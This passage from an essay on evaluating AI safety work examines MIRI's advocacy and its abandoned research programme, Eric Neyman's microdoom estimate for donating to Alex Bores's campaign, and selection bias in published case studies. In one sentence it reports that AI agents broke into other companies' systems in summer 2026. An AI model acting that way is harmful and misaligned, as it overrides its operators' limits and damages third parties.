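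It is also hard to say how much of the change in public opinion MIRI caused. Concern would have risen without it, because ChatGPT made AI widely familiar, well-known AI scientists gave their own warnings, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' systems. MIRI said in late 2025 that some members of Congress had told it the book affected their thinking, but that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It was still hoping to hire somebody to measure which of its messages worked. A campaign can fail despite bringing in sales, invitations and donations, so MIRI will find it difficult to tell whether its own has worked until somebody makes that measurement.

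The case is better evidence about honesty and persistence. MIRI said publicly that its main research programme had failed, while it still depended on donors, and it ended the programme. Its staff then kept working even though they expected to lose. This is roughly what the idea of dignity is supposed to encourage, but MIRI announced the failure more than a year before Yudkowsky wrote about dignity, so the slogan can't have caused the announcement.

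MIRI's beginnings also show how badly a group can misjudge whether its work helps or harms. MIRI later concluded that its first few years of work had pushed in exactly the wrong direction. Yudkowsky found the mistake by examining an assumption, without waiting for a disaster. This gives some support to the claim that careful thought can show whether a project does good or harm. But it is only one case, and the error was very large. Smaller errors of the same kind would be harder to find.

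### Neyman's estimate for a congressional campaign

The clearest published attempt to act on an explicit estimate of impact concerns a donation rather than a research project. In October 2025, Eric Neyman recommended donating to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill. Neyman chose the campaign by comparing it with other uses of the same money.

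One part of the calculation asked what it would cost to raise Bores's chance of winning the Democratic primary by one percentage point. Neyman gave a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, so each extra vote added about 0.0016 percentage points and a full point needed about 625 votes. He guessed that a vote cost $300 in advertising. Money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements, and he took off 10% in case opponents responded by spending more:

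cost of one percentage point = 625 × $300 / (2.5 × 0.9) ≈ $83,000

He rounded this to $85,000.

The other part asked how much a win would reduce existential risk. Neyman thought that wise decisions by the US government, compared with unwise ones, would lower the risk by 5 percentage points. He attributed a tenth of that to Congress, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office:

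0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 200 microdooms

A donation of $85,000 would then avert 2 microdooms, at $42,500 each.

In December Neyman estimated that donations made that month were worth about 25 times as much as donations to standard AI safety charities. For donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover, he reduced this to about 10 times. The estimates differ because he thinks most of the value lies in futures that go extremely well. He gives a 75% chance of no takeover, but only a 20% chance that the future then goes extremely well. On those figures, raising the second probability by one percentage point is worth 3.75 times as much as raising the first by one point. A donor who accepts all his political forecasts but disagrees about what counts as a good outcome could therefore get a very different multiple.

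Another analyst rebuilt the part of the model about winning the election and found it reasonable but too precise. Neyman's middle range for the cost of a percentage point spanned a factor of about 4, while the rebuilt version spanned a factor of 11, mostly because nobody knows what it costs to change a vote. This was the best-documented part of the model, since elections have turnout figures and studies of campaign spending. Research projects have nothing comparable, so an estimate for one is likely to be even more uncertain.

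The earlier formula for adjusting a lead reduces an apparent 25-fold advantage to about 1.5-fold if the reliability is 0.12, and to about 2.5-fold if it is 0.29. Someone who believes that donation opportunities differ more than that example assumed should keep more of the lead.

Neyman revised his figures in public. In April 2026 he published *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, which changed several of them:

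| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bores wins | 20% | 30% |
| Votes gained from $3,500 in advertising | about 12 | about 5 |
| Cost of one percentage point | $85,000 | just under $350,000 |

Much of the increase in cost was expected, since early money had been worth more. The rest came from heavier spending by everyone, though the closer race partly offset this. Neyman had also expected Bores to say little about AI. Instead, Leading the Future, a political group funded by people in the AI industry, made Bores its main target, and he talked about AI constantly. Neyman thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favourable press coverage.

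Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote, according to Fortune (2026). Groups in favour of AI safety, including one backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future $8 million opposing him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* adds that a group backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, so not all the money in the race came from AI groups.

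The defeat is very weak evidence about whether the donations were a good idea, because Neyman had always thought Bores would probably lose. In November 2025 a prediction market gave Bores about a 10% chance, while Neyman's published estimate was 20%. A loss had a probability of 0.9 under the market's estimate and 0.8 under Neyman's, so it favours the market's estimate by only 1.125 to 1. It would take 26 such losses in a row to favour the market's estimates by 20 to 1. By April the market's estimate had risen to 30%, in agreement with Neyman's.

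The effect of the money is harder still to test. Detecting whether an extra $85,000 raises the chance of winning from 20% to 21% would require comparing about 25,000 races with the extra money to 25,000 without it. The margin is a little more informative than the result. According to an automated summary by AInauten, the count was 39.1% to 35.0%. With the usual turnout of about 90,000, that is a gap of roughly 3,700 votes. Closing it would have cost another $2.6 million at Neyman's April rate, so no single donor could have changed the outcome. The donations weren't necessarily a mistake, because their value came from the chance that the race would be much closer.

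No election result could test the estimate of 200 microdooms, but Lasher's later pledge to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, reported by Fortune, is relevant to it. The value of electing Bores is the difference between him and whoever would otherwise win, so if Lasher does 60% as much for AI safety as Bores would have, the estimate falls to 80. However, the campaign may have partly caused Lasher's pledge, in which case the money did some good even though Bores lost.

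Neyman had also warned that other politicians would draw the wrong lesson from a narrow result, treating a one-point loss very differently from a one-point win although the two are nearly the same evidence about the power of AI money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubts that the defeat will frighten future candidates away from supporting AI safety.

A researcher can learn less from this case than a donor can. A donor can decide in an afternoon, can't legally give the campaign more than $7,000, and learns on a known date whether the candidate won. A researcher commits months or years, gets better at the work over that time, and can change direction if an early result is disappointing. The case supports writing down each part of an estimate separately, because Neyman could then say which parts had changed and by how much, but it offers no evidence that using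 such an estimate would lead a researcher to the right project.

### Who tells the story

The accounts of all four cases come mainly from people who took part in them or wanted to make a point with them. Google DeepMind's team, for example, used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for its new approach. The team acknowledges that it picked the audit as an unusually clear demonstration and that its real reasons for the approach come from many other projects, which readers can't examine in the same way.

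When the team announced its change of direction, a commenter thanked Nanda and added, "Most people pivot quietly." If so, the published cases could be very misleading. Suppose 100 teams use the same procedure and 10 succeed, and that 80% of the successful teams write up their story but only 5% of the unsuccessful ones do. Readers would see 8 successes and 4 or 5 failures, and would conclude that a procedure with a 10% success rate works almost two-thirds of the time.

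Published failures may be unusual too. A team can admit a failure more easily once it has something better to announce, and both Google DeepMind's team and MIRI described theirs while explaining a new strategy. A team in that position has to make the old approach look bad enough to justify leaving it. Nobody still committed to the old approach had an equal say in either account.

MIRI's record is especially hard to judge from outside because for years it kept most of its research private, fearing that publication would speed up AI. In a discussion of its fundraiser, somebody asked which of its projects had been great successes and how it could tell. An employee, speaking personally, named the mathematical research and the book. The employee also thought that an ambitious research push around 2020 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing, and that MIRI's staff seemed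 well calibrated about projects' chances of working. All of that may be true, but Open Philanthropy could support a similar claim about calibration with a record of scored predictions.

Neyman's estimate is less affected by this problem, because he published it eight months before the vote and couldn't withdraw it afterwards. But he was recommending the best opportunity he could find among many, so the optimizer's curse still applies.

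Research groups could make their histories much more informative by doing what he did, for every project they start and not only the promising ones. Listing each project with a sentence on what the team expects, and by when, would take minutes. Readers could then count the projects that were never reported on again.
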